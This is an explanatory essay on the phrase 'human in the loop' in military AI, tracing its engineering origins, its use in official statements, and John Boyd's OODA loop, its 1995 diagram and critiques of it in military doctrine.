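# "Human in the loop" and the OODA loop in military AI: the case against the loop metaphor

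## What "human in the loop" means and where the phrase comes from

"Human in the loop" means that a machine does not act until a person gives a command or an approval. The phrase comes from engineering. Officials now use it mostly to answer the worry that artificial intelligence (AI) will end up choosing whom a weapon kills in war. In July 2025, for instance, the US Air Force described an exercise in which its people worked with AI systems on a faster "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. It said the purpose was to measure how the machine could "support, not replace, the human in the decision loop". DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, quotes this and many similar statements in *The End of the Loop* (2026) and wants the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025) to give up the phrase.

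The engineers who first put a human in a loop were thinking of something older and simpler than the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of combat by the American fighter pilot John Boyd. Some writers take the phrase "human in the loop" to refer to Boyd's model.

### In, on and out of the loop

A standard set of definitions for weapons comes from *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. A weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". A weapon with a human on the loop selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop selects and attacks targets "without any human input or interaction". Human Rights Watch (2013) later matched these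 terms to those of Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons, where a weapon with a human on the loop is a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system".

A "human command" can take many forms. Human Rights Watch counted remote-controlled drones as robotic weapons, so a pilot who fires after following a car for two hours is in the loop. An officer who presses "approve" beside a target that software picked ten seconds earlier is also in the loop.

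Human Rights Watch used "fully autonomous weapon" for any out-of-the-loop weapon, and also for on-the-loop weapons whose human supervision is so limited that it hardly counts. It cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured "lethal autonomous robots" (Thurnher's term) but wanted them to have a human override. Thurnher wrote that oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". In 2012, people who disagreed about whether to build these weapons already agreed that a person could be present without providing effective oversight.

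### A thermostat, with and without a person

A control loop is a circuit in which a sensor's reading changes an action, and the sensor then reads the effect of that action. A household thermostat is the usual example. Someone sets it to 20 degrees. When its thermometer reads 18, the thermostat switches the boiler on. The room warms, and when the reading is a little above 20, the thermostat switches the boiler off. This is a loop because the boiler's heat reaches the same thermometer whose reading turned the boiler on. Engineers call such a circuit closed. A heater on a timer is open because it runs from six to eight however hot the room gets.

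A person is literally in the loop when she replaces the automatic switch, reading the thermometer and working the boiler by hand. The circuit now runs through her, so if she falls asleep, the house goes cold.

If the same boiler is rewired to light only after she presses a button, she is in the loop in Human Rights Watch's sense. If the thermostat runs while she watches a display with an off switch beside it, she is on the loop. If it runs while she is away on holiday, she is out of the loop. Even then, somebody chose the 20 degrees, and whether that choice is part of the loop depends on where one draws the loop, a question that becomes serious with missiles and drones.

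### Autopilots and supervisors

An early use of the phrase, though perhaps not the first, is in Pedelty's *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report to NASA on whether AI was ready for use in space. Pedelty concluded unequivocally that it was not. The review divides control systems into "closed-loop systems without a human in the loop", which follow fairly constant commands, as a thermostat does, and "those systems containing a human in the loop".

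At first, Pedelty wrote, engineers left people out only where they understood a system thoroughly and had a simple measure of its performance. Everywhere else, a person had to supply judgment and adapt to events. Engineers then extended automation by repeating the same steps. They got a system working with a human in the loop, worked out what the person did to control it, and designed machinery to do the same. They could remove the person if the machinery was precise and reliable enough. Otherwise the person stayed, but had less tedious work and more attention for other tasks.

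Pedelty's example was the aircraft autopilot, which could hold an aircraft steady in roll, pitch and heading, and possibly follow a radio beam. This left the pilot free to plan the flight and navigate, though the pilot still had to look out for other aircraft, bad weather and obstructions. Engineers use the term function allocation for deciding which tasks go to people, which to machines, and which to both. Pedelty described a simple rule in which the machine took the routine tasks and the pilot took the rest, with the machine's share growing as sensors improved.

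Pedelty reported that designers had difficulty getting an exact description of the tasks the pilot was actually performing, even though they knew the pilot was in the loop.

Pedelty also used the phrase only for control systems. A separate chapter covers systems that gather and analyse data, which Pedelty calls "man-machine systems" when a person makes the final decision. Much military AI is closer to these data systems than to the autopilot. This includes decision-support systems, which sort data, propose targets or suggest actions but fire nothing themselves.

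The reason for having a person in the loop has also changed. Pedelty's 1965 review begins its research recommendations with replacing the human in the control loop, who was there because the machinery was not yet good enough. Officials who promise today to keep a human in the loop are promising to do so even if the machinery could manage alone, for legal and moral reasons that are absent from Pedelty's review.

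In the 1970s the engineer Thomas Sheridan described what people do once a computer has taken over the moment-to-moment steering. He called it supervisory control. In the definition quoted in *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017), one or more operators program a computer now and then and receive information from it continually, while the computer "itself closes an autonomous control loop" through motors or other devices. The inner circuit runs from sensor to computer to motor and back without any person. The outer circuit runs from the computer to the operator's display, and from the operator's instructions back to the computer. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a diagram by Sheridan and co-workers in which a sensor-and-motor circuit extends to include a person, and accepts it as a real case of a human in the loop.

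Under Human Rights Watch's definitions, many such supervisors would be "on the loop", because the computer acts and they watch. Rahwan, who writes about AI in general, nevertheless traces "human in the loop" to this arrangement, and also applies the phrase to many other cases, such as someone who helps train a spam filter by marking an email as spam.

Rahwan describes two functions for the person in the loop. One is to notice when the machine goes wrong and correct it. If a drone's vision system mistakes a civilian for a combatant, the operator, "it is hoped", overrides it. The other is to give the system somebody accountable, who would bear the consequences of a mistake and therefore has a reason to prevent it. The two functions can be separated, because an operator who has no means of seeing an error can still take the blame for it.

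The word "loop" is also ambiguous, and Wilson and colleagues trace the ambiguity through research on automation. It can mean a flow of information, as when a friend keeps you in the loop without expecting you to act, or a control loop, in which your actions change what happens next. When Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris wrote in 1995 about the poor performance of people "out of the loop", they Meant mainly the information loop, on Wilson and colleagues' reading. Such people have lost situation awareness, the grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A soldier whose approval a weapon requires, but who gives it without situation awareness, may be in the loop by Human Rights Watch's definition and out of it by Endsley and Kiris's.

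Wilson and colleagues also argue that AI decision systems contain no loop once in use. Data reach such a system from many sources, but its decisions do not routinely travel back to those sources, so it lacks the feedback that makes a thermostat a loop. This seems too strong for targeting. After a strike, drones or satellites often photograph the damage, and analysts can use the pictures to help choose the next target. But this feedback is slow, and the person who approved the strike may never see it.

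### The phrase in official speech

By 2003 the British air marshal Brian Burridge, writing about drones in a defence journal, could expect readers to recognise "the debate about the human-in-the-loop" (quoted by DiNapoli). Burridge thought the law of armed conflict leads one to expect that a human at the end of the chain will make the last assessment of whether an attack is proportionate. But Burridge also wanted to keep the commander and the analyst in the loop, so it already included several people doing different jobs.

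In its 2009 flight plan for unmanned aircraft, the US Air Force predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring how machines carried out certain decisions, rather than in it. Marra and McNeil quote this passage in *Understanding “the Loop”* (2013), an article on the regulation of drones. They found the language of the debate too imprecise to show how new drones would differ from old ones, and proposed reading "the loop" as Boyd's OODA loop.

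General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command and NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that guards North American airspace, presented the same move as a necessity. At a Senate hearing in February 2020, Senator Gary Peters asked him about human involvement in military decisions. He replied that the forces had to get away from "human in the loop", or in some systems "the human is the loop", and adopt "human on the loop". Machines would then do what machines can and should do, at "the speed of relevance". People would keep the decisions they have to make on ethical and moral grounds, but his answer still treated a human in the loop as a source of delay.

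Others have kept using the phrase as an assurance, and DiNapoli's collection shows the range of situations it covers. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, told reporters in 2021 that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". In a 2024 framework on AI and national security, the White House forbade agencies to use AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Congressman Bill Foster asked that December for "a very strong human in the loop". But in February 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, had said he no longer thought it possible to keep a person in the loop each time a machine decides something by itself.

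Officials can also promise human involvement without using the word "loop". On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Donald Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on the military use of AI. Bessent said no major military operation should start "without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Czech news site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (2026), asked whether a commander's approval of the whole operation would be enough or whether someone would have to confirm each strike. Washington had not explained. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentioned keeping AI under human control but gave no specific limits on military systems.

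The difference matters because people checking a machine's work sometimes show automation bias, the tendency to accept its output without enough checking. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, gives a recent case. In September 2026 CNN reported that the US military, during the war with Iran, had prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the mistake. Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias, but that goes further than the evidence, because CNN's report did not establish how the analyst had used the AI. Still, humans were involved throughout, and the military launched aircraft because of the false report. A defender of human oversight could fairly add that the boarding did not go ahead.

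### The criticism as a claim to test

DiNapoli objects that "human in the loop" sets no threshold for the quality of a person's involvement, and Wilson and colleagues object that it obscures what people do when they work with machines. On this view, the phrase gives a person's position but leaves out what they have to do, whether they can pay attention to it in the time they have, and what the screens and controls let them see and change. Still, a weapon that cannot fire without a command does differ from one that can, and DiNapoli grants that the loop described simpler machines well enough. The criticism can be tested against cases. If the critics are right, people in the same position should do well in some systems and badly in others, depending on the task, their attention and the interface, and moving a person from "on" to "in" the loop without changing those factors should make little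 difference. If position alone makes most of the difference, then the officials' promises have substance.

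## Boyd's OODA loop, from air combat to the 1995 diagram

Marra and McNeil wanted the drone debate to read "the loop" as Boyd's OODA loop, which most people know as a repeating circle of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. Boyd talked about the loop for some twenty years before he drew it in 1995. His diagram is not a circle, and one of its arrows bypasses the decision step, which matters if a person's place in the loop is supposed to be the moment of deciding.

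John Boyd joined the US Air Force in 1951, flew in Korea at the very end of the war, and then spent six years studying and teaching tactics at a fighter school in Nevada. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's briefings as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), says Boyd never lost his standing $40 bet that he could start with any pilot on his tail and be in position to shoot that pilot down within 40 seconds. Boyd retired as a colonel in 1975 and spent much of the time until his death in 1997 giving briefings. He gave more than 1,500 in all but published almost nothing. He left one short essay, several sets of slides, notes in margins and some bad tape recordings. Brown and Osinga published transcripts of the recordings in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025). Boyd also kept changing his slides after their last dated versions, according to Slightly East of New, the website of his associate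 Chet Richards, so the date on a briefing is only a rough guide to when he had a particular idea.

### Energy, and what it left out

Boyd moved from Nevada to Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where he and the mathematician Tom Christie worked out energy-manoeuvrability theory, a way of comparing fighters on paper. A fighter stores energy as height and speed, and the pilot can trade one for the other. The total per unit of weight is h + v²/2g, where h is height, v is speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. An aircraft flying at 200 metres a second at a height of 5,000 metres has a total of about 7,000 metres, so in principle it could coast up to that height before it ran out of speed. The total changes at the rate (T − D)v/W, where T is the engine's thrust, D is drag and W is weight. In a hard turn, drag can exceed thrust, which makes the rate negative, and the aircraft loses height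 or speed.

Boyd did these calculations for American and Soviet fighters at different speeds, heights and g-forces, using several hundred thousand dollars' worth of computer time that he had taken through dummy accounts. According to Hammond, the results showed that every Soviet fighter was more manoeuvrable than its American counterpart.

The 1974 fly-off between two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and the YF-17, upset the view at the time that a pilot should save or gain energy and never throw it away. In a lecture to Marine officers, *Discourse on Winning and Losing* (1989), Boyd described how he made several groups with computer simulations of air combat say which aircraft was better before they saw the flight data. The groups were partly right, but they could not explain their errors. It turned out that the test pilots were deliberately dumping energy to turn very hard for a moment, then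 quickly regaining it.

A real air fight usually involves many aircraft, so a pilot needs to get in, shoot and get out. He can turn so sharply that an attacker behind him overshoots and ends up in front. But if he stays in that turn he spirals towards the ground, and while he concentrates on one opponent another can come up behind him. Boyd called sudden changes of manoeuvre "fast transients". On a slide near the front of "Patterns of Conflict", his longest briefing, he generalised from them that to win, one should operate at a faster tempo than the opponent or, better, get inside the opponent's cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action.

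Boyd traced the loop to work on the YF-16 and YF-17 and to anomalies in their flight tests. He denied that he had found it over Korea, where popular histories often place its origin. His account appears in a note he wrote in the margin of an early 1980s critique of "Patterns of Conflict" by Roger Spiller, a professor at the US Army's Combat Studies Institute. Brown, who reproduces the note, hopes it will correct the record for good. It probably should, though Osinga still counts Korea among the experiences that shaped Boyd's thinking.

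Boyd also took some time to settle on the four steps. Chuck Spinney, one of his closest associates, drew up a chronology that Richards published in *How Boyd finally got to the OODA loop* (2020). According to the chronology, Boyd started with orient, decide and act, and didn't add observation until 1975. Hammond says that the first step was originally "sensing", which Boyd dropped because nobody could talk about a "SODA loop" without laughing.

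### The Sabre and the MiG

Boyd used the Korean War as an example, where American F-86 Sabres fought Soviet-built MiG-15s. By the usual measures, the MiG was the better aircraft. It climbed and accelerated faster in all conditions, held a steady turn better, and in some conditions could also turn more sharply at a given instant. In the 1989 lecture, Boyd used his four steps to explain why the Sabre still had the advantage.

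The Sabre had a large bubble canopy, while the MiG's pilot had a more restricted view. The Sabre's pilot could therefore see the MiG more easily than the MiG's pilot could see him, even though the MiG was the smaller target. This helped him orient himself, as did American training, in Boyd's view, and gave him a better basis for a decision. Boyd attributed the Sabre's advantage in the last step, action, to its fully hydraulic controls, which worked like power steering in a car. Its pilot could switch from a turn one way to a turn the other way while the MiG lagged. After a series of these reversals, which pilots call a scissors, the MiG would slide out in front of the Sabre's guns. But the MiG could win if the Sabre's pilot stayed in one turn.

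Osinga writes that the energy model let Boyd attribute American success to training, the view from the cockpit and fast transients. The model can hardly have done this by itself, because its equations include thrust, drag, weight and speed but have no term for what the pilot can see or how quickly the aircraft responds to the controls. The MiG also climbed and accelerated better. American success seems better understood as a case that Boyd's second theory could explain but his first could not.

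The canopy explanation for the Sabres' success is plausible, but their kill ratio does not establish it. The traditional ratio of 10 to 1, which Hammond repeats, comes from American wartime claims, and later researchers who also used Soviet records have put it far lower. Even a correct ratio could not show how much the canopy contributed, because the two sides also differed in their training and their controls. Boyd's lecture gave no count of fights that a pilot won by seeing the other first. His point about the controls is easier to test, since it implies that Sabres should have done well in quick reversals and badly in long turns.

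### Taking ideas apart

"Destruction and Creation", an essay Boyd finished in September 1976, argues that people take old ideas apart and use the pieces to make the mental pictures by which they orient themselves. Boyd called the first operation analysis and the second synthesis. In later briefings he illustrated this with a snowmobile. Someone who knows about skiing, motorboats, bicycles and toy tractors can break up all four, keep the skis, outboard motor, handlebars and treads, and combine them into a machine that nobody would think of from any one of the four alone.

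People then use the new idea and refine it by checking it against what they see. After a while, what they see stops fitting the idea. Boyd took this from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who described how scientists work within a framework until anomalies accumulate. Refining the idea further does not help at that point, and people have to break it up again using material from outside it.

Boyd supported this with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and the second law of thermodynamics. He argued that together they mean nobody can determine the nature of a system from within it, and that trying to do so produces confusion and disorder. This does not follow from the logic or the physics. Gödel's theorems, for example, are about formal systems that can express arithmetic, not military organizations. But Boyd's practical advice holds without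 this argument, because a commander who checks his ideas only against his other ideas will be slow to notice that the world has changed.

### Getting inside an opponent's loop

Osinga dates the first draft of "Patterns of Conflict" to 1977 and the last to 1987. In that time it grew from a 90-minute talk to one of more than four hours, covering warfare from the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu through Napoleon to the blitzkrieg and modern guerrilla war. Slightly East of New points out, beside Spinney's chronology, that the briefing is about operating inside the OODA loop but contains almost nothing about the loop itself.

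The word "inside" comes from dogfighting. A pilot chasing an opponent through a hard turn tries to stay inside that turn, and must do so quickly, before a third aircraft arrives. In conflict generally, getting inside an opponent's loop means changing the situation before the opponent has finished responding to it. The opponent then acts on an outdated understanding of the situation, the action fails, and the opponent's understanding gets worse. Boyd called the gap between what people think is happening and what they have to deal with a "mismatch".

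Boyd explained the effect to the Marines using the example of an office. A boss gives you a task, adds a second when the first is taking up about 80 per cent of your capacity, and then adds a third before you have finished either. This is very uncomfortable in an office, and he thought that people whose lives were at stake would break down.

Someone in the audience pointed out that none of this required acting first. Boyd agreed, and admitted that he sometimes forgot to say so. "I can be slow as long as I slow his down even more," he said. One can slow an opponent with ambiguity and deception, as a basketball team does when it breaks the other side's rhythm. Boyd argued that the guerrillas in Vietnam operated at a faster tempo than the Americans, although they moved very slowly, because the Americans were too disoriented to keep up.

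In Boyd's plan for stopping a blitzkrieg, small, fast reconnaissance and anti-tank teams harass the attacking columns, delay them and fall back. Their reports help senior commanders decide which sectors to thin out and which to strengthen. The attackers push on through the thin sectors, bunching up in some places and stretching out in others, and the defender's main force then hits them from the flank and rear. Even if the attackers cover ground fastest, they are moving where the defender wants them. In a note that Richards published as *Speed versus Quickness*, Spinney writes that Boyd came to see quickness, as distinct from raw speed, as the crucial factor because he was describing several interacting loops.

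Boyd also wanted to isolate the opponent. In "The Strategic Game of ? and ?", first drafted in 1986, he reduced strategy to interaction and isolation. One side keeps in touch with the outside world and possible allies, and tries to cut the other off from both. An isolated opponent has only old ideas to work with, and "Destruction and Creation" argues that these will go stale.

*Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, an article from Marine Corps University, describes Boyd's list of the stages by which a force falls apart, from uncertainty and doubt to panic and chaos. Doubt, an early stage, is enough on its own to slow an opponent's orientation and so delay the decision and action that follow.

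If a slow force counts as faster whenever it wins, this wider meaning of tempo makes the theory fit every outcome and predict none. Boyd did name some signs to look for during the fighting, including widespread confusion, frequent encirclements and large numbers of prisoners. These signs are rough, as he acknowledged by calling them qualitative, and they can have other causes, such as hunger or a shortage of ammunition. But they at least allow an observer to say that a force has lost control before knowing who won.

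### Why orientation comes to dominate

By 1982, when he wrote the first draft of "Organic Design for Command and Control", Boyd thought that orientation governed the other three steps. Orientation, he wrote, shapes how people observe, decide and act. It consists of the images and impressions of the world that people form from their genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences and the circumstances unfolding around them.

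In a later lecture, Boyd demonstrated this with a party game. Twenty people sit in a circle and pass a message from one to the next. Each tries to repeat it exactly, but it comes back changed because each person has a different orientation and so stresses some parts and plays down others. Boyd said that people who work together grow more alike in orientation, though never identical.

Boyd saw a military advantage in similar orientations because people who have them can leave a great deal unsaid, which saves the time needed to write, send and read explicit instructions. A team that has trained together for years acts on a glance, and an army whose officers share an outlook can issue short orders and still act in harmony. Boyd admired the German practice in which a superior and a subordinate made something like a contract. The superior said what the mission had to achieve and gave the subordinate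 wide freedom in how to achieve it, and the subordinate could object if the aim was unrealistic or the resources too small.

Boyd therefore did not want commanders approving every step. In the same briefing, he argued that command should mean telling people clearly what to do, and control should mean finding out what is happening without interfering. A headquarters that made everyone focus on its own procedures would lose touch with events and eventually fall apart.

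The danger of shared orientation is that people who think alike can all be wrong together. Boyd's remedy was to expose people with different skills to a variety of situations, so that each could observe the others as well as the events. He did not say how much variety a force can have before its members stop understanding one another without words.

### The sketch of 1995

Hammond and Osinga both stress that Boyd never drew the familiar circle with four arrows, but he did describe it. In the 1989 lecture he said that people observe, form images of the world, choose what to do, do it, observe the consequences and go through the loop again. Richards makes the same point in *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, and says that when Boyd began to fit his last briefing together in the early 1990s, he found a simple circle inadequate. Critics who attack the circle are thus attacking something Boyd taught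 for years, although he was already saying things about orientation that did not fit it.

Richards pointed out in a 2016 post that the circle is slow if a person has to complete each step in turn. Another problem is that a person can go around it faster by making worse decisions.

Richards tells the story of how Boyd came to draw the loop in *Boyd for Business & Innovation — 2* (2014). Boyd was reluctant to draw anything, probably because he feared people would turn any diagram into dogma. Spinney persuaded him by arguing that others would draw the loop if he did not, and would most likely draw a circle. Boyd gave in, but insisted on calling it a "sketch" and putting "loop" in quotation marks.

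The sketch appears in *The Essence of Winning & Losing*, a five-slide briefing dated 28 June 1995. From left to right, its four parts are observation, orientation, decision and action. Three arrows marked "feed forward" connect them in that order and are the part of the sketch closest to the familiar circle.

Three kinds of input reach observation from outside. Boyd labelled them outside information, unfolding circumstances and unfolding interaction with the environment. For a pilot, these might be a radio warning, approaching cloud and an enemy aircraft's reaction to the pilot's last turn.

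Orientation is by far the largest part and contains five elements. People bring three of them with them: genetic heritage, cultural traditions and previous experiences. The fourth, new information, comes from observation. The fifth is analysis and synthesis, the process of taking ideas apart and recombining them that Boyd described in "Destruction and Creation". He connected all five to one another, so past experience affects how a person takes in new information, which can in turn change how they interpret that experience. Brown stretches the term "genetic heritage" to include the effects of diet, sleep and hangovers.

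Two arrows marked "implicit guidance and control" leave orientation. One goes back to observation and represents how people's existing picture of the world directs where they look and what they notice. The other goes forward to action, bypassing decision. It covers what people do without stopping to choose, because they have done or practised it so often. In 1989 Boyd called this ability *Fingerspitzengefühl*, German for "fingertip feeling", and gave the ice-hockey player Wayne Gretzky as an example of someone who had it. He said that some of it is natural and a lot of it comes from training and experience.

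When people do stop to choose, the arrow from orientation leads to decision, which Boyd labelled "hypothesis", and then to action, which he labelled "test". The labels come from "Conceptual Spiral", his 1992 briefing on science and engineering, in which he compared the OODA loop to scientific method. A scientist observes, takes ideas apart and recombines them, proposes a hypothesis and tests it. On this view, a decision is a guess about what an action will achieve, and taking the action shows whether the guess was right. If a commander treated an order as settled and nobody checked its results, Boyd's loop would not be complete.

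The results return to observation by three routes. One line marked "feedback" comes from action and another comes from decision. The third route runs from action into the environment and back, carrying the response of the environment, which includes the enemy. A decision can plausibly provide feedback before anyone acts on it because somebody who has made a choice knows what ought to happen next and can look for it. When Air University Press published the briefings in 2018, a printing error cut off part of the diagram, and the press issued a corrected version of the figure in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*.

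These return lines give the sketch a control loop in the engineer's sense. A simple control loop, such as a thermostat set to 20 degrees, keeps its setting however badly it suits the people in the room. Drawing on the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, whom Boyd read, Osinga similarly contrasts a thermostat, which adapts by applying one fixed scheme, with a more capable system that can replace its scheme when it stops working. In Boyd's sketch, orientation does the replacing, which is why he could describe the whole sketch as a process of evolution.

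### One attack, told twice

An imaginary Sabre pilot has a MiG diving on him from behind and to the right. In the four-step version of the loop, he sees the MiG, judges that it will be in range within seconds, chooses a hard right turn and pulls the stick. He then sees the MiG following him round, judges that it will hold this turn better than he can, chooses to reverse to the left, and does so. The MiG slides past in front of him and he fires. In this version, he has gone round the loop twice and won because the MiG's pilot went round more slowly. To improve his chances, his air force would look for ways to speed up each step.

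In Boyd's full diagram, the sequence starts before the pilot sees the MiG. He sees it because he was already looking over his right shoulder, towards the sun, where his instructors drilled him to look and where the last attack came from. The arrow from orientation back to observation represents this influence. When his wingman shouts a warning, he starts turning before he has thought about it or decided anything, which is represented by the arrow from orientation to action.

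Now he does decide. He knows from training that MiGs are slow to change direction, so his hypothesis is that this one will overshoot if he reverses. He tests it by reversing.

Suppose the reversal fails. The MiG's pilot has met Sabres before, does not follow the reversal, and climbs away to attack again from above. The Sabre's pilot looks ahead, where his decision led him to expect the MiG, and sees empty sky. Boyd wanted to cause this kind of mismatch in his enemies. To recover, the Sabre's pilot has to break up his idea of how MiGs behave and form a new one that fits an opponent who will not enter a scissors. He might then keep his speed up and wait for the next dive, or leave.

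If a pilot keeps the old idea and only goes round the circle faster, he will reverse again, sooner, and be low and slow when the MiG comes back. A careful user could fit all of this into the circle's "orient" step, but nothing in the drawing shows that it belongs there. The drawing gives the four steps equal weight and one direction, so speed is the natural thing to improve. Later enthusiasts for faster decisions, including some who now want AI to make them, have often read it that way.

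The two versions also differ on where a supervisor would have to intervene. Suppose an officer on the ground must approve each of the pilot's decisions. On the circle, everything passes through "decide", so the officer controls everything. On the sketch, the officer never gets to approve the pilot's first turn, because no decision came before it. The officer does get to approve the reversal, but by then the pilot requesting it already believes that the MiG will overshoot. If the officer has only the pilot's description to go on, he cannot independently find out that this MiG will not.

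## The OODA loop in military manuals and the objections to it

In 1997, two years after Boyd drew his sketch, the US Marine Corps reissued its basic manual, *Warfighting*. A note at the back explains his loop the old way, as four steps in a row, in which each side observes, makes an estimate of the situation, decides and acts. Because the action has changed the situation, "the process begins anew". According to the note, Boyd argued that the side that consistently completes the cycle faster gains an advantage "that increases with each cycle". The other side's reactions become slower by comparison, and so less effective, until events overcome it.

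Most critics of the OODA loop are objecting to something like the version in this note. Boyd's defenders answer that he meant something better. Both can be right, because armies can only follow the version they were taught, which may not be the one Boyd meant.

### What the Marines took from Boyd

Boyd gave "Patterns of Conflict" at the Marines' Amphibious Warfare School in January 1980, and an instructor there, Michael Wyly, then worked with him to change what the school taught. John Schmitt later wrote *Warfighting*, first published in 1989, under the guidance of General Alfred Gray and consulted Boyd while writing it.

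The loop appeared only in a note in that edition too, as Kratman points out in *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*. Kratman, a former US Army infantry officer who rejects the theory almost entirely, suspects that many Marines do not believe it either, though he admits this is a guess. In another note, the Corps credits Boyd with the idea of implicit communication as a tool of command, meaning that people who share an outlook need few orders. The Marines therefore took both the cycle and the reason for sometimes skipping a step in it, but because they put the two in separate notes, a reader who looks up "tempo" (how fast a force completes successive decisions and actions compared with its opponent) finds only the cycle.

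The wording is close to that of the *Maneuver Warfare Handbook* (1985) by Lind, a civilian defence analyst who did much to publicise Boyd's ideas. Lind argues that the side that consistently goes through the "Boyd Cycle" faster gains a "tremendous advantage", because by the time the slower side acts, the faster one is already doing something different.

Military thinkers then applied the loop to a whole chain of command, according to Bryant (2003) in *Critique, Explore, Compare, and Adapt (CECA)*, a report for Canada's defence research agency. Each level has its own loop inside the loop of the level above. If a platoon finishes its loop quickly and reports what it has found, the company above it can observe and orient sooner. Bryant writes that the loop entered the doctrine of the United States and other NATO countries "without a great deal of critical examination".

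According to Raska's *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025), the OODA loop also contributed to network-centric warfare, a mid-1990s American and NATO plan to link sensors, commanders and weapons so that a force could decide and strike sooner. The loop is still the usual starting point. In August 2026, *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, a commentary from INSS at the US National Defense University, proposed a longer version, "dOODAc", which adds people's existing dispositions at the start and the consequences of their actions at the end.

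### Did Boyd shape AirLand Battle?

AirLand Battle was the US Army's doctrine for fighting a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. The Army introduced it in Field Manual 100-5 in 1982 and developed it further in 1986. Many accounts treat it as Boyd's work. Raska says more carefully that Boyd's ideas "arguably" influenced it. Greenwood and Hoffman, both retired Marine officers, state the influence as fact in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* and cite Jamie Holm's 2021 study of Boyd's impact on Army doctrine.

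Kratman says the claim is false. The Army taught him AirLand Battle at Fort Benning in 1984 and at Fort Leavenworth in 1988, and he heard nothing about Boyd or the loop at either. He learned mostly geometry. The Army would strike deep behind the front so that Soviet units reached the battle a few at a time, leaving the leading ones isolated with open flanks. The nearest thing to a loop was a lesson in timing, which was that one can plan around an enemy who flies his aircraft hard this week, because many of them will soon be down for maintenance.

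Kratman's memory is good evidence of what the Army taught one officer, but weaker evidence of what the manual's writers had read or heard. The 1982 manual also made agility one of its four basic tenets and explained it as acting faster than the enemy. Kratman leaves this out, though it sounds a good deal like Boyd. But soldiers had valued acting first long before Boyd, so the resemblance does not show where the writers got the idea. Boyd's circle had certainly been arguing with the Army. In 1976 Lind met General William DePuy, who was responsible for the Army's previous doctrine, and criticised that doctrine severely. Boyd was probably one influence among several, but a similar emphasis on speed is not enough evidence that AirLand Battle came from the OODA loop.

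### Does the faster side's lead grow?

Simple arithmetic can test part of the claim in the Marines' note. If one side needs ten minutes for each cycle and the other needs fifteen, then after half an hour the faster side has completed three cycles and the slower side two. After an hour they have completed six and four. The faster side's lead has grown from one cycle to two, but the slower side still takes fifteen minutes per cycle.

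As long as the slower side looks afresh each time, its information stays about equally out of date all day rather than getting steadily worse. When it acts at minute 15, it uses what it saw at minute 0, and its opponent has acted once in the meantime. At minute 30, it uses what it saw at minute 15, and its opponent has acted once or twice in the meantime.

The advantage builds up as the note describes only if some further condition holds. The slower side might start again whenever the situation changes, so that an opponent who interrupts it every ten minutes keeps it from ever acting, which is the paralysis Boyd wanted to cause. Or the damage might carry over from one cycle to the next, as it does in a dogfight, where each reversal leaves the MiG further out in front of the Sabre. Damage may not carry over on the ground, where an army that loses three small actions while falling back on its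 own supplies and reserves can end up stronger than it began.

The arithmetic so far also treats every decision as equally good. Suppose the faster side makes six decisions an hour and 60 per cent of them are sound, while the slower side makes four and 90 per cent are sound. Both then make 3.6 sound decisions an hour. The figures are invented, and the example assumes that each decision is sound or unsound independently of the others, but it shows that deciding faster does not always produce more sound decisions.

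| | Six an hour, 60% sound | Four an hour, 90% sound |
|---|---|---|
| Sound decisions per hour | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Unsound decisions per hour | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of a sound decision within 10 minutes | 60% | 0% |
| Chance within 15 minutes | 60% | 90% |
| Chance within 30 minutes | 94% | 99% |

Which side is better off depends on the deadline and the harm an error would do, not just on speed. The faster side is better off if a missile will arrive in twelve minutes, because the slower side will not have decided anything by then, but the slower side is better off if fifteen minutes are available. If an unsound decision means firing on one's own aircraft, the faster side makes that mistake six times as often.

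Boyd would have objected, fairly, that the two sides do not work separately, because his method uses one side's actions to spoil the other's decisions. If the faster side's moves confuse the slower side so much that only 70 per cent of its decisions are sound, the slower side drops to 2.8 sound decisions an hour and falls behind. But hurrying can also spoil one's own decisions. Which effect is larger will differ from one fight to another, and the loop does not show which it will be.

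### Storr, and the loop Boyd never drew

Jim Storr, a British officer, argued against the loop using figures for an army division, in a passage quoted by Osinga and reprinted in Richards's *Boyd's OODA Loop* (2020). A division apparently takes 24 hours to carry out an operation and at least 12 to plan one, so if it went through the steps in order, its loop would last at least 36 hours. Yet divisions reacted far faster in the Gulf War and other recent operations. Storr's explanation was that armies observe, orient and act all the time, rather than in sequence, and make a decision now and then. He concluded that "there is no OODA loop" and called the idea of getting inside the enemy's decision cycle "deeply flawed".

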